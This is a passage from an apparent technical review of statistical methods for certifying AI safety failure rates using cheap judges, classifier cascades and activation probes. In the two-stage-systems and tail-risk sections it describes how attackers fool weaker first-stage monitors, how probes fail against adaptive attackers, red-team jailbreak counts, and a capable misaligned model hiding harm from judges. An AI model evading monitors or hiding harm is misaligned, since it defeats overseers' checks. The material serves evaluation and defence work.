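The score is the share of responses that the oracle accepts. Under this condition, ρ² is at most 0.5. The scores multiply the value of each oracle label by 1/(1 − ρ²), so they can at most double it. The theorem covers binary labels, a random calibration sample and any unbiased method, meaning one whose estimate is right on average. Dorner and colleagues also prove that no unbiased method beats prediction-powered inference with the best weight in this setting.

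In a safety evaluation, the model's score is the share of safe responses. The condition therefore holds when the judge mislabels at least as many responses as the model fails on, regardless of either model's general ability. The safer the model, the more accurate the judge must be to avoid the limit. In the worked example, the model fails on 5% of responses. The scorer with the 5% FPR mislabels 5.25%, so the limit applies, and the actual factor is 1.7. The scorer with the 1% FPR mislabels only 1.45%, so the limit does not apply, and the factor is 3.7.

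The number 2 is easy to explain when harm is fairly rare. Suppose a judge makes exactly as many mistakes as there are harmful responses. It is most useful if it catches every harmful response and all its mistakes are false alarms. Half of its flags are then wrong, and ρ² is close to one half.

A scorer can agree with the oracle on most responses without reducing the number of oracle labels needed. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time, and a scorer flags 5% of responses at random. The scorer agrees with the oracle on 90.5% of responses and gets the failure rate right on average, but ρ is zero. The evaluator can't know that the average is right without checking it against oracle labels, so using the scorer saves no labels.

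Dorner and colleagues measured how far a judge could reduce the number of oracle labels needed on two standard tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and MT-Bench (comparisons of chatbot answers). The reduction stayed below a factor of 2 except when the best judges of the time evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting one judge report probabilities instead of verdicts helped somewhat, and raised the factor slightly above 2 for a model a little weaker than the judge. Dorner and colleagues name two main ways around the limit. The first is to choose the sample more cleverly than at random, although their results with stratified samples suggest modest gains. The second is to use judges on tasks where judging is much easier than answering, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. Spotting harm may well be such a task, and the tuned judges on SORRY-Bench suggest that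 training helps, but the evaluator still has to compare the judge's error rate with the model's failure rate.

### Efficient estimators

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ranks the methods by their variance in large samples. When the judge and oracle labels are both binary, maximum likelihood, prediction-powered inference with the best weight, and an estimator based on the efficient influence function tie for the lowest variance. Plain prediction-powered inference has a higher variance, and the Rogan-Gladen correction has the highest unless the judge is perfect.

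The efficient estimator replaces each automatic score with the average oracle label among responses with that score, averages these values over all responses, and corrects the result using the remaining errors in the calibration set. With a flag-or-pass scorer, this is equivalent to choosing the best λ because there are only two values to estimate. With a graded score, a single weight fits a straight line between score and harm, while the efficient estimator can fit a curve. In the simulations, the flexible versions gave the narrowest intervals when the true relation was curved, and their intervals still contained the true value about as often as they should. The efficient estimator is therefore the better choice for a scorer that gives a probability or a rating from 1 to 5, if there are enough labels to fit the curve.

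In the simulations, the Rogan-Gladen correction gave intervals about ten times as wide as those of the efficient methods when the judge was right 60% of the time on both kinds of response.

A test on real data was less encouraging than the ranking suggests. The researchers took people's votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, kept 10% of the votes as oracle labels, and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 predict the rest. In three of the six cases, raw judge scores were so biased that their 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. The efficient methods gave intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen. But each calibration set held 41 to 49 votes, and a simple interval from those votes alone would have been about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The correction prevented wrong conclusions, but the judges were too weak to improve on the oracle labels alone.

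### Constrained maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood treats the failure rate R, the TPR and the FPR as three unknowns, and chooses the values that make all the observed labels most probable. Write n₁₁ for the number of harmful calibration responses that the scorer flags, n₁₀ for those it passes, and n₀₁ and n₀₀ for the safe responses it flags and passes. If the scorer flags m₁ responses in the large set and passes m₀, the quantity to maximise is

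n₁₁ log[R × TPR] + n₁₀ log[R(1 − TPR)] + n₀₁ log[(1 − R) × FPR] + n₀₀ log[(1 − R)(1 − FPR)] + m₁ log f + m₀ log(1 − f)

where f is the flag rate, FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R. The first four terms use the oracle labels as direct evidence about R, which the "Noisy but Valid" test does not.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, add limits on how good or bad the scorer can be. They calculate 75% credible intervals for the TPR and FPR from the calibration set and allow only values inside them. In the earlier case where the scorer flagged all five harmful responses, the TPR interval runs from about 71% to 98% if it excludes 12.5% of the probability at each end. This rules out a TPR of 100%. The intervals narrow as more labels are added.

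The limits make the estimate less variable but can bias it, because a 75% interval often leaves out the true value. Shen and colleagues accept this risk and judge the method by its mean squared error, which counts both bias and variance. That error was up to about 9% lower than for the other methods that treat all responses alike. Another version groups responses by the judge's confidence and fits separate error rates for each group. Its mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than the best competitor's. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

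This makes the method attractive for estimating a failure rate during development, when the evaluator has only a few dozen labels. It is harder to recommend for a certificate, because a lower average error does not limit how often the procedure passes an unsafe model, and any bias towards a low failure rate makes passing one more likely. Feng and colleagues tried a similar idea, limiting the TPR and FPR to ranges that the evaluator already believes contain the true rates. This brought their test closer to the version with known error rates, but they warn that it can certify too many unsafe models if the true rates lie outside those ranges.

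### Reusing labels from other models

The methods with the lowest variance need fresh oracle labels for every model. The Rogan-Gladen correction and the "Noisy but Valid" test can instead use calibration labels pooled from many earlier models, because the scorer's TPR and FPR may stay the same even if the failure rate changes. With 10,000 old labels, 500 of them for harmful responses, and the scorer with the 5% FPR, a model would have an even chance of certification at a failure rate of 4.3% instead of 3.5%. No method in the table does as well with that scorer and 1,000 fresh labels, except the one that assumes the TPR and FPR are known exactly.

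*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies what happens when a judge's error rates differ between models. It measures judge quality by Youden's J (TPR − FPR) and stability by ΔJ, the difference in J between two models. In one set of simulations, J was 0.3 for the first model. When J was 0.6 for the second, the correction with shared labels was further from the truth than the raw judge scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. Prediction-powered inference with labels from each model remained fairly accurate.

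He then compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When Mistral Large judged the mathematics answers, its J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that could be due to chance. On biology, its J was 0.38 for Qwen but 0.09 for Gemma, which is hardly better than guessing. In the biology comparison, sharing labels between the models could produce a confident result that put the less accurate model ahead. These tests measured correctness rather than harm and involved only two models, but the algebra is not specific to correctness or to these two models.

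Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and ΔJ with a confidence interval before trusting a shared correction. If the interval excludes zero, the evaluator should not share labels, but sharing may still be wrong even if it includes zero. He also notes that checking ΔJ takes labels from every model, which offsets some of the labels saved by sharing.

ΔJ can fail to detect the change that is most dangerous for a certificate. Suppose the scorer's TPR and FPR fall from 90% and 5% to 88% and 3% on a new model. J is still 0.85, so ΔJ is zero. But the correction still subtracts the old 5% FPR, so a model with a 6% failure rate appears to have a 3.6% rate, low enough for the pooled test to certify it under the 5% limit. The evaluator therefore has to check the FPR itself. Measuring an FPR of about 5% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 fresh oracle labels on safe responses, more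 than the 1,000 labels that prediction-powered inference needed.

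## What can cheap scores do when harmful responses are rare?

The 5% limit in the last worked example is lenient. For a well-defended model, the limit may be 1%, 0.1% or lower. A scorer that saves many oracle labels when 5% of responses are harmful can save almost none at these rates, even if its TPR and FPR stay the same.

### Why the same scorer loses value

When the oracle labels a random sample and cheap scores are plentiful, ρ² is the largest share of oracle labels that the scores can save. For a scorer that only flags or passes responses, with R for the failure rate and f for the flag rate,

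ρ² = (TPR − FPR)² × R(1 − R) / [f(1 − f)]

In the running example, R is 1%, the TPR is 0.9, the FPR is 0.05 and the flag rate is 0.0585, so

ρ² = 0.85² × 0.0099 / (0.0585 × 0.9415) = 0.00715 / 0.05508 ≈ 0.13

and the scorer saves about 13% of the labels. With an FPR of 0.001, the flag rate would be 0.00999 and

ρ² = 0.899² × 0.0099 / (0.00999 × 0.99001) = 0.00800 / 0.00989 ≈ 0.81

for a saving of about 81%. Both scorers catch 90% of the harmful responses. The next table gives the saving at other failure rates, still with a TPR of 0.9.

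| Failure rate | FPR 5% | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 83% | 87% |
| 5% | 41% | 73% | 88% |
| 1% | 13% | 42% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 7% | 43% |

When harm is rare, ρ² is roughly the TPR multiplied by the precision. In the running example, only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, so the precision is 15%. Multiplying that by the TPR of 0.9 gives about 14%, close to the exact value of 13%. Catching every harmful response with the same FPR would raise the saving only from 13% to 16%. To save half of the labels, a scorer with a TPR of 0.9 needs an FPR below the failure rate.

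At a 1% failure rate, the scorer saves almost no money overall. Suppose an evaluator buys 1,000 oracle labels at $1 each, then scores those responses and 10,000 more at one cent each. With the scorer that has a 5% false positive rate, the 1,000 labels become as informative as about 1,130 labels without it. The scores cost $110 and save about $130 on labels. At a 5% failure rate, the same $110 saves about $590 on labels.

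The image-sharing company Pinterest faces this problem when it estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. It uses a language model to label a daily sample, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations, an FPR of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. They therefore tune the labelling prompt mainly for a low FPR, subject to a minimum TPR, and recommend correcting the estimate once the FPR exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. Because false alarms inflate a rare rate, the team treats a sudden rise as suspect until experts have checked the items that contribute most to it.

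### What it costs to check the passed responses

A scorer with no false alarms can still miss harmful responses. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the responses the scorer passed are harmful, an evaluator must have the oracle check a random sample of 2,995 of them and find none harmful (the zero-failure rule).

The required sample size doesn't depend on how good the scorer is or how many responses it has scored. A better scorer only makes it more likely that the sample contains no harmful responses. If 0.05% of the responses the scorer passed are harmful, a sample of 2,995 will contain none 22% of the time, and if 0.01% are harmful, it will contain none 74% of the time. An evaluator who wants to make the claim separately for five kinds of attack needs five samples of this size.

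At $1 a label, this check costs ten times as much as certifying a 1% limit with 299 oracle labels and no scorer. A looser check is enough if the oracle also labels every flagged response. Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses, of which 30 (0.3%) are harmful, and the scorer flags 27 of the harmful ones and misses three. The oracle finds those 27 when it labels the flagged responses. To claim that fewer than 1% of the 10,000 responses are harmful, the evaluator must then rule out 73 or more harmful responses among those the scorer passed, a rate of about 0.77%. This takes 388 oracle labels on passed responses, with no harm found in any of them.

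| Method | Oracle labels | Chance that this model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, no harm allowed | 299 | 41% |
| Random sample, up to four harms allowed | 913 | 86% |
| FPR 5%: every flag and 388 passed responses | about 914 | 88% |
| FPR 0.1%: every flag and 408 passed responses | about 445 | 88% |

The scorer with the 5% FPR saves nothing here, because the oracle has to label about 500 false alarms. The scorer with the 0.1% FPR halves the number of labels, and its scores cost $100. Both results apply only to these 10,000 responses. A claim about future responses to similar prompts would need a further allowance for chance.

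### How many labels to buy, and where

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how to divide a fixed budget between cheap scores and oracle labels. Every response gets a cheap score G, and with probability π it also gets an oracle label H. A response without an oracle label contributes G to the average, and one with a label contributes

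G + (H − G)/π

Dividing the error by π makes each checked response stand for the unchecked ones, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the scorer is.

Write c_G and c_H for the two prices and MSE for the mean of (H − G)². The scorer is worthless, and the evaluator should buy only oracle labels, if

MSE ≥ Var(H) × c_H / (c_H + c_G)

Otherwise, the best share of responses to send to the oracle is

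π = √[ (c_G / c_H) × MSE / (Var(H) − MSE) ]

For labels of 0 and 1, the MSE is simply the share of responses that the scorer mislabels, and Var(H) is R(1 − R).

If a model fails 20% of the time, the scorer with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05 mislabels 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 6% of responses, and Var(H) is 0.16. If the oracle costs 100 times as much as the scorer, the best share of responses to send to the oracle is √(0.01 × 0.06 / (0.16 − 0.06)), or about 7.7%. With $1,000 and oracle labels at $1 each, the evaluator scores about 11,400 responses and buys oracle labels for about 890 of them. The variance is 48% of what 1,000 oracle labels alone would give, so the standard error falls from 1.26 percentage points to 0.87.

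At a 1% failure rate, the same scorer mislabels 5.05% of responses while Var(H) is only 0.0099, so by the formula the evaluator should not use it. Calibration makes it barely worth using. Counting each flag as 0.154 and each pass as 0.001, the average harm in each group, lowers the MSE to 0.0086, slightly below the threshold of 0.0098. The oracle should then label 26% of responses, and the variance is only 6% lower than if the whole budget went to the oracle. This reduction is smaller than the 13% calculated earlier because the evaluator now has to pay for the scores.

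The scorer becomes far more useful if its scores also determine which responses the oracle labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the best probability of sending a response to the oracle is proportional to the square root of the scorer's expected squared error on responses of that kind, up to a maximum probability of 1. In the running example, that square root is 0.36 for flagged responses and 0.033 for passed ones, so a flagged response should be about 11 times as likely to get a label. At these prices, the best plan is to label every flagged response and about 9% of the passed ones. This reduces the variance to 31% of the oracle-only figure, compared with 94% when the oracle labels a random sample of responses.

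Low variance does not make this plan safe to use for a certificate, though. A budget of $1,000 buys labels on about 550 passed responses, and more than half the time none of them is harmful. The estimate is then about 0.9%, and its standard error ignores missed harm. Any missed harm that does appear in the sample counts as 11 in the estimate. An exact bound avoids this problem, but 550 labels with no harm rule out only rates above about 0.54% among the passed responses.

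The experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues cover outcomes that are more evenly split, such as how often GPT-4 answers people's questions better than Claude 2.1. The oracle was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap scorer was a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. When the sampling rates came from comparisons of other models, the method reached a typical error of five percentage points with about 40% of the budget needed when using the oracle alone. The gains were smaller when the researchers set the rates from the first 200 labels.

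Labeling uncertain cases more often did little better than using the best fixed labeling rate, except on a set filtered to contain only very easy and very hard comparisons. The scorer's reported uncertainty predicted its errors poorly. None of the datasets measured harm, so an evaluator should check how well a safety scorer's uncertainty predicts its errors before using it to choose which cases to label.

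Pinterest's system similarly favors items with more views and higher risk scores from the company's safety models when it samples, then weights each item in the estimate by the inverse of its chance of being sampled. It never uses the risk score as a label. A small constant added to every score ensures that even the lowest-scoring items can be sampled, so Dobi and colleagues expect worse risk models mainly to widen the confidence intervals and add little bias.

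### CELEUS

All these plans fix the number of labels in advance. An evaluator would often prefer to check the results as they arrive and stop when they are clear, but that invalidates an ordinary certificate, as the extension from 299 to 473 labels did. *CELEUS* (2026) presents a method that allows this kind of stopping. The cheap scores help choose which responses the oracle labels, and the guarantee holds however bad those scores are.

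The evaluator starts with a fixed pool of N items and a cheap score for each. The method then repeats four steps:

1. It draws one unlabelled item at random, favouring those with uncertain cheap scores but giving every item at least a minimum chance.
2. The oracle scores that item.
3. The method makes a new estimate of the pool's average. It adds the earlier oracle scores to the cheap scores of all the other items and divides by N. It then adds the new item's error (oracle score minus cheap score), divided by N times the item's chance of selection.
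4. It updates the evidence against every possible value of the average and discards any value for which the evidence has reached a fixed threshold. The values that remain form the confidence interval.

The evidence is an e-process, a running quantity that starts at 1 and is unlikely ever to grow large if the value being tested is true. In the paper's settings, the evidence against the true value has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching the threshold of 40. That limit covers all rounds together, so the evaluator can check the evidence after every label. Another 2.5% chance of error allows for the difference between the pool and the wider population it came from.

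The researchers first checked the guarantee on simulated data. Intervals from an earlier method, Cer-Eval, were supposed to have 95% confidence but missed the true value in 16.1% of trials, because the method's practical version uses the same labels to group the data and to build the interval. Intervals from *CELEUS* missed it in 2.1%.

They then counted how many labels each method needed to get an interval five percentage points wide. The baseline used an e-process with random sampling and no cheap scores.

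| Task | Baseline | *CELEUS* without cheap scores | *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (topics of news stories) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (toxic continuations) | 745.5 | 765 | 529 |

On the first three tasks, the full method used 54% to 62% fewer labels than the baseline. Much of that reduction came from better statistics, since the version without cheap scores already used 37% to 46% fewer. Cheap scores and targeted sampling together cut the remaining number by 18% to 37%.

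The saving on the safety task was only 29%, and this may be an overestimate because the researchers tried five values for the minimum chance of selection on the same data and reported the best one. The "oracle" was ToxicBERT, a small classifier, rating text from a 72-billion-parameter model. The cheap score was ToxicBERT's rating of a smaller model's response to the same prompt. The experiment therefore tests the sampling method but not whether the scores agree with human judgments.

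The interval was five points wide, more than the 4.7% average toxicity it measured, so it is no use for certifying rare harm. Collecting more labels does not shrink the allowance for the wider population, because that depends on the size of the pool. With these settings, the allowance adds about 0.5 points on each side for the pool of 99,442 prompts and would add 1.5 points for a pool of 10,000. An evaluator with 10,000 responses could therefore never use this version to certify a 1% limit for the population, even after labelling all of them. A claim about the pool alone does not need the allowance.

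### Two-stage systems

Companies that monitor live conversations often put a cheap classifier in front of a costly one. The cheap classifier reads everything and passes doubtful cases on, much as an evaluator might send only flagged responses to the oracle. The total cost is

cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

Activation probes are the first stages that need the least computation. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a very small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The probe adds little computation because the model has already produced the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter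 classifier.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), tested such monitors on prompts that ask for help with biological weapons and compared them with separate classifiers of several sizes. The best cheap probes did better than a classifier that costs 2% as much to run as the main model, but worse than one that costs 9% as much. Retraining only the main model's last layer did about as well as a classifier that costs 25% as much. Using either method as a first stage before a full-size classifier cut the cost to less than a tenth, with little loss of accuracy. For example, if a probe costs 0.1% as much as the full-size classifier and passes on 5% of harmless prompts, the system costs 5.1% as much as running that classifier on everything. The 0.1% is the study's illustrative figure, because Anthropic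 keeps the real costs secret.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* applies the idea in production. Its classifiers judge each response together with its prompt. Hired attackers tried to extract detailed answers to questions about weapons. In the table, an attack counts as serious if it succeeded on more than five target questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused | Serious attacks found |
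|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier combined with the probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The small classifier sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage, and the probe sent about 5.5%. The small-classifier system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, and the final system used about 40 times less. Not all of the savings came from having two stages, because a newer second-stage model and a more efficient pipeline accounted for a factor of three.

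The attack counts are too small to show that the final system is the most robust. At the rate found for the small-classifier system, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 serious attacks on average, so finding only one would not be unusual. The refusal rate is stronger evidence, though it doesn't measure how much harm the system misses. If the system refuses only 0.05% of all traffic, its FPR on that traffic can't be much above 0.05%, which is low enough to be useful even when harm is rare.

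In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use a probe to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The system accepts the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a large model. With about 8% of cases going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. They also report a combination that beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

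Like other scorers, probes have trouble with new conditions. Probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers redesigned them, and the new designs did little against attackers who adapt to them. A probe also depends on the internals of one model, so it can become less reliable when the developer updates that model. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats this as a separate transport problem, and warns that even an AUROC of 0.998 doesn't prove that a monitor is identifying malicious content.

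A second stage can't catch harm that the first stage has cleared. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues count every prompt that doesn't reach the second stage as harmless, and they warn that an attacker then only has to fool the weaker model. They had not yet tested their monitors against attackers trying to do this.

In the running example, the measured failure rate would be 0.9% instead of 1% even if the second stage were perfect. If a new attack cut the first stage's TPR from 90% to 40%, the measured rate would fall to 0.4%, and the model would seem to have become safer. Only random oracle checks of the responses the first stage didn't flag would reveal the problem. Checking 1% of them would find at least one of the 60 missed harmful responses less than half the time. Checking 5%, about 470 responses, would do so 95% of the time.

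### Harm that almost never appears

Most evaluations sample one or a few responses per prompt, which is enough to estimate an average failure rate but not to find every prompt that can produce a harmful response. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave two small models 5,694 prompts, first five times each and then 150 times. The average failure rate hardly changed, at 7.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.63% for Gemma 3n E4B in both rounds. But among prompts with no failure in the first five responses, 16.0% produced at least one within 150 responses from Qwen, and 3.8% from Gemma.

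Cheap information about the prompts helped find these hidden failures. The researchers trained a classifier on each prompt's wording and meaning and the results of its first five responses. The 10% of prompts it ranked riskiest contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's. Ranking by prompt length did worse than chance for Qwen but helped somewhat for Gemma. The classifier is a reasonable way to direct a search, but most hidden failures lay outside its top 10%.

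Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable response, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 responses per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

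Sampling on this scale is too expensive for routine use, so Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of harm by importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations that makes refusal less likely. They sample responses from this unsafe version, have a judge label each one, and weight it by how likely the original model was to write it:

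estimate = average of [ (probability under original model / probability under unsafe model) × judge's label ]

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times. The unsafe version does so once in ten, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely to come from it as from the original. Among 500 responses from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful, and each gets a weight of 0.001. The estimate of the original model's harmful response rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.0001, which is correct. If we sampled 500 responses from the original model instead, 95% of the time none would be harmful.

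If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few responses with huge weights will dominate the average. The researchers therefore blend the two models, or have the unsafe one write only the first part of a response, and search for the settings that work best. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful responses, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

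Importance sampling reduces the number of responses needed but does not make the judge more accurate. The estimate converges on the probability that the judge flags a response, and when harm is this rare, false alarms can easily make up most of the flags. In the example, each harmful answer adds 0.000002 to the estimate. Both models write ordinary refusals about equally often, so each refusal has a weight near 1. A single false alarm on a refusal would therefore add about 0.002, 20 times the true probability.

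Repeated sampling has a similar weakness. A judge with an FPR of only 0.01% would wrongly flag at least one of 10,000 safe responses to a request 63% of the time. The fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge that Angell and colleagues used was evidently better than that on Olmo's refusals, because it flagged nothing for 82% of the requests, but it may do worse on models with more varied safe answers. In the coin-flip audit, people rejected nearly four in five of the flags that such a judge raised on responses to attacks. The same caution applies to the hidden failures found by Broadwater and Broadwater. Their judge agreed with a person on 80% of 200 responses, and an FPR of 0.02% would be enough to create a false hidden failure for 3% of prompts, close to the 3.8% they report for Gemma.

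Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges can make mistakes and that a capable misaligned model could hide harm from them. Their method also needs access to the model's weights and a fixed list of prompts. The choice of prompts matters because rewording a request can greatly change the risk of a harmful response. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised the estimated probability from 0.02% to 45%.

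Importance sampling gives an estimate without a guarantee. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) instead calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model responds harmfully to a given prompt. The upper bound comes from ordinary random sampling. The lower bound comes from a search that explores possible responses token by token, favouring those that seem likely to turn harmful. The exact probabilities of the harmful responses it finds are added up, and this sum can't exceed the true probability, even if the search misses most of them. For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, the bounds were about 4 in 10 million and 5.2%. The lower bound proves that the model can give a flagged response, but only the upper bound could help certify that such responses are rare, and the search doesn't tighten it. The "safety oracle" in the main experiments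 was a list of three phrases, so the bounds there apply to the appearance of those phrases, not to harm.

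## What happens when responses are selected or trained against the scorer?

A validation study measures a scorer's errors on responses that were not selected by score. Many systems, however, use scores for selection or training. A chatbot may generate several responses and show the user the one with the best score, a developer may keep whichever version of a model gets the fewest flags, and a training run may use the scorer's output as its reward. All three create selection pressure towards responses and models with good scores, some of which score well because they are safe and others because the scorer is wrong about them.

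### Picking the best of N

Suppose a developer tries several versions of a model's standing instructions and keeps the one with the lowest failure rate according to the scorer. Every version really fails 2% of the time. The scorer's estimates are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, perhaps because each version changes how the model words its safe answers. With ten versions, the lowest estimate is about 1.2% on average. With 1,000 versions, it is about 0.4%, well below a 1% limit, even though the chosen version still fails 2% of the time. This happens because the developer is selecting the version whose failure rate the scorer underestimates most.

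Ma and Zhao call this effect the selection tax. They prove that if a scorer's errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected overrating of the best-scored of N candidates is at most

2σ√(ln N)

This bound comes to 3.0σ for N = 10 and 5.3σ for N = 1,000. The actual figures in the example are lower, at 1.5σ and 3.2σ. Ma and Zhao also prove that with equally good candidates and independent normal errors, the overrating grows like √(ln N), as the bound does. This growth is slow, since a hundred times as many candidates only about doubles the error in the example. But it has no limit, and it occurs even when the scorer is unbiased.

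Selection can still be worth doing. If the versions' true failure rates varied as much as the scorer's errors, about half of the winner's apparent lead would be real. The developer would get a better model than by choosing at random, but should not report the winning score.

Searching for responses that the scorer flags turns up false alarms, which make some attacks look stronger than they are. If the search is instead for responses that the scorer passes, it turns up harmful responses that the scorer missed, the errors that can make a certificate wrong.

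### Safety hacking

Some systems use two scorers. The model generates N responses, a safety filter discards those it classifies as harmful, and the system returns the remaining response that a reward model scores highest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies what happens when the filter lets a few harmful responses through. The paper uses the term "safety hacking" for cases where the system returns one of these harmful responses.

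The filter's mistakes only determine which harmful responses are available. How often the system chooses one depends on how the reward model scores them against the safe responses, and especially on the very highest scores. In the worst case, some missed harms outscore every safe response that the filter admits. Write ψ for the chance that a single generated response is one of these high-scoring missed harms. The system chooses a harmful response whenever at least one of them is among the N, so

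chance of a harmful choice ≥ 1 − (1 − ψ)^N

| Responses generated (N) | ψ = 1% | ψ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

The zero-failure rule uses the same arithmetic. An evaluator needs 299 random responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a harm that occurs in 1% of responses, and a system that generates 299 responses has the same chance of finding such a harm and showing it to the user. The second column applies to the running example, where missed harms make up 0.1% of all responses, if every missed harm outscores the safe responses.

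This happens whenever very high rewards become relatively more common among missed harms than among safe responses as the threshold rises, even if the harmful responses don't outscore every safe one. Wachi and colleagues show this in a simulation where 39% of responses are safe and admitted, 1% are missed harms, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The missed harms are worth less than the safe responses (0.2 against 0.8), but the reward model's errors on them are five times as large. The share of harmful choices rises from 2.3% with one response to 99.96% with 8,192. Choosing at random from the admitted responses keeps the share near its starting level, so the filter alone does not explain the rise.

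The effect was much milder in real language models. The experiment used 714 harmful requests from three benchmarks, with 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, and the HarmBench classifier determined which were actually harmful. With Beaver as the reward model, the system chose a harmful response that the filter had missed for 9.1% of requests at N = 1 and 13.4% at N = 256, excluding cases where the filter rejected every response. With Skywork as the reward model, the rate fell to 6.8%.

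The harmful choices at N = 256 were of two kinds. In the first, no safe response had passed the filter, which happened in 1.6% of cases with either reward model. In the second, the reward model scored a harmful response above the best safe one, which happened in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. Both systems had the same responses and the same filter, so the difference comes entirely from the reward models. We would therefore learn little about the complete system from a certificate that covered only the filter and the language model.

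These figures depend on the HarmBench classifier, which wrongly flagged 22% of safe responses in the retest by Eiras and colleagues. Some of the "missed harms" may therefore be safe responses that Llama Guard 3 was right to admit. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier is not ground truth. The experiment supports the claim that the choice of reward model can raise or lower the rate of harmful choices, but it does not show the near-certain failure that the theory allows.

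One way to limit the damage is to stop the system from concentrating too heavily on the top-scored responses. Wachi and colleagues measure this concentration with a number C, which is 1 if the system chooses at random from the admitted responses and 2 if it chooses at random from the better-scoring half. If a share κ of the admitted responses is harmful, then

chance of a harmful choice ≤ κ + √[(C − 1) × κ(1 − κ)]

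With κ at 1% and C at 2, the limit is about 11% however many responses the system generates. This caps how much selection can multiply the filter's errors but doesn't remove them. The restrained method can also do worse than simply taking the top-scoring response. With Skywork at N = 256, it chose harmful responses in 8.7% of cases, compared with 6.8% for taking the top score.

### Auditing the selected responses

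An evaluator can measure the effect of selection directly by having the oracle label the responses the system selects. Ma and Zhao compare this with an audit of random responses. Suppose the system generates 100 responses to each prompt and shows the one its scorer rates safest, and the evaluator wants to certify that it shows a harmful response less than 1% of the time. In the worst case, the system shows a harmful response whenever the scorer has missed one among the 100. A random audit would therefore have to show that harmful responses missed by the scorer make up less than about 0.01% of all responses, which takes roughly 30,000 oracle labels with no missed harm among them.

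The alternative is to run the whole system on a random prompt, let it select one of its 100 responses, and have the oracle label only that response. If the evaluator does this 299 times and finds no harm, the zero-failure rule gives the 1% certificate. In the running example, the 299 labels cost $299 and scoring the 29,900 responses costs another $299, so the audit costs about $600 instead of $30,000, not counting the cost of generating the responses.

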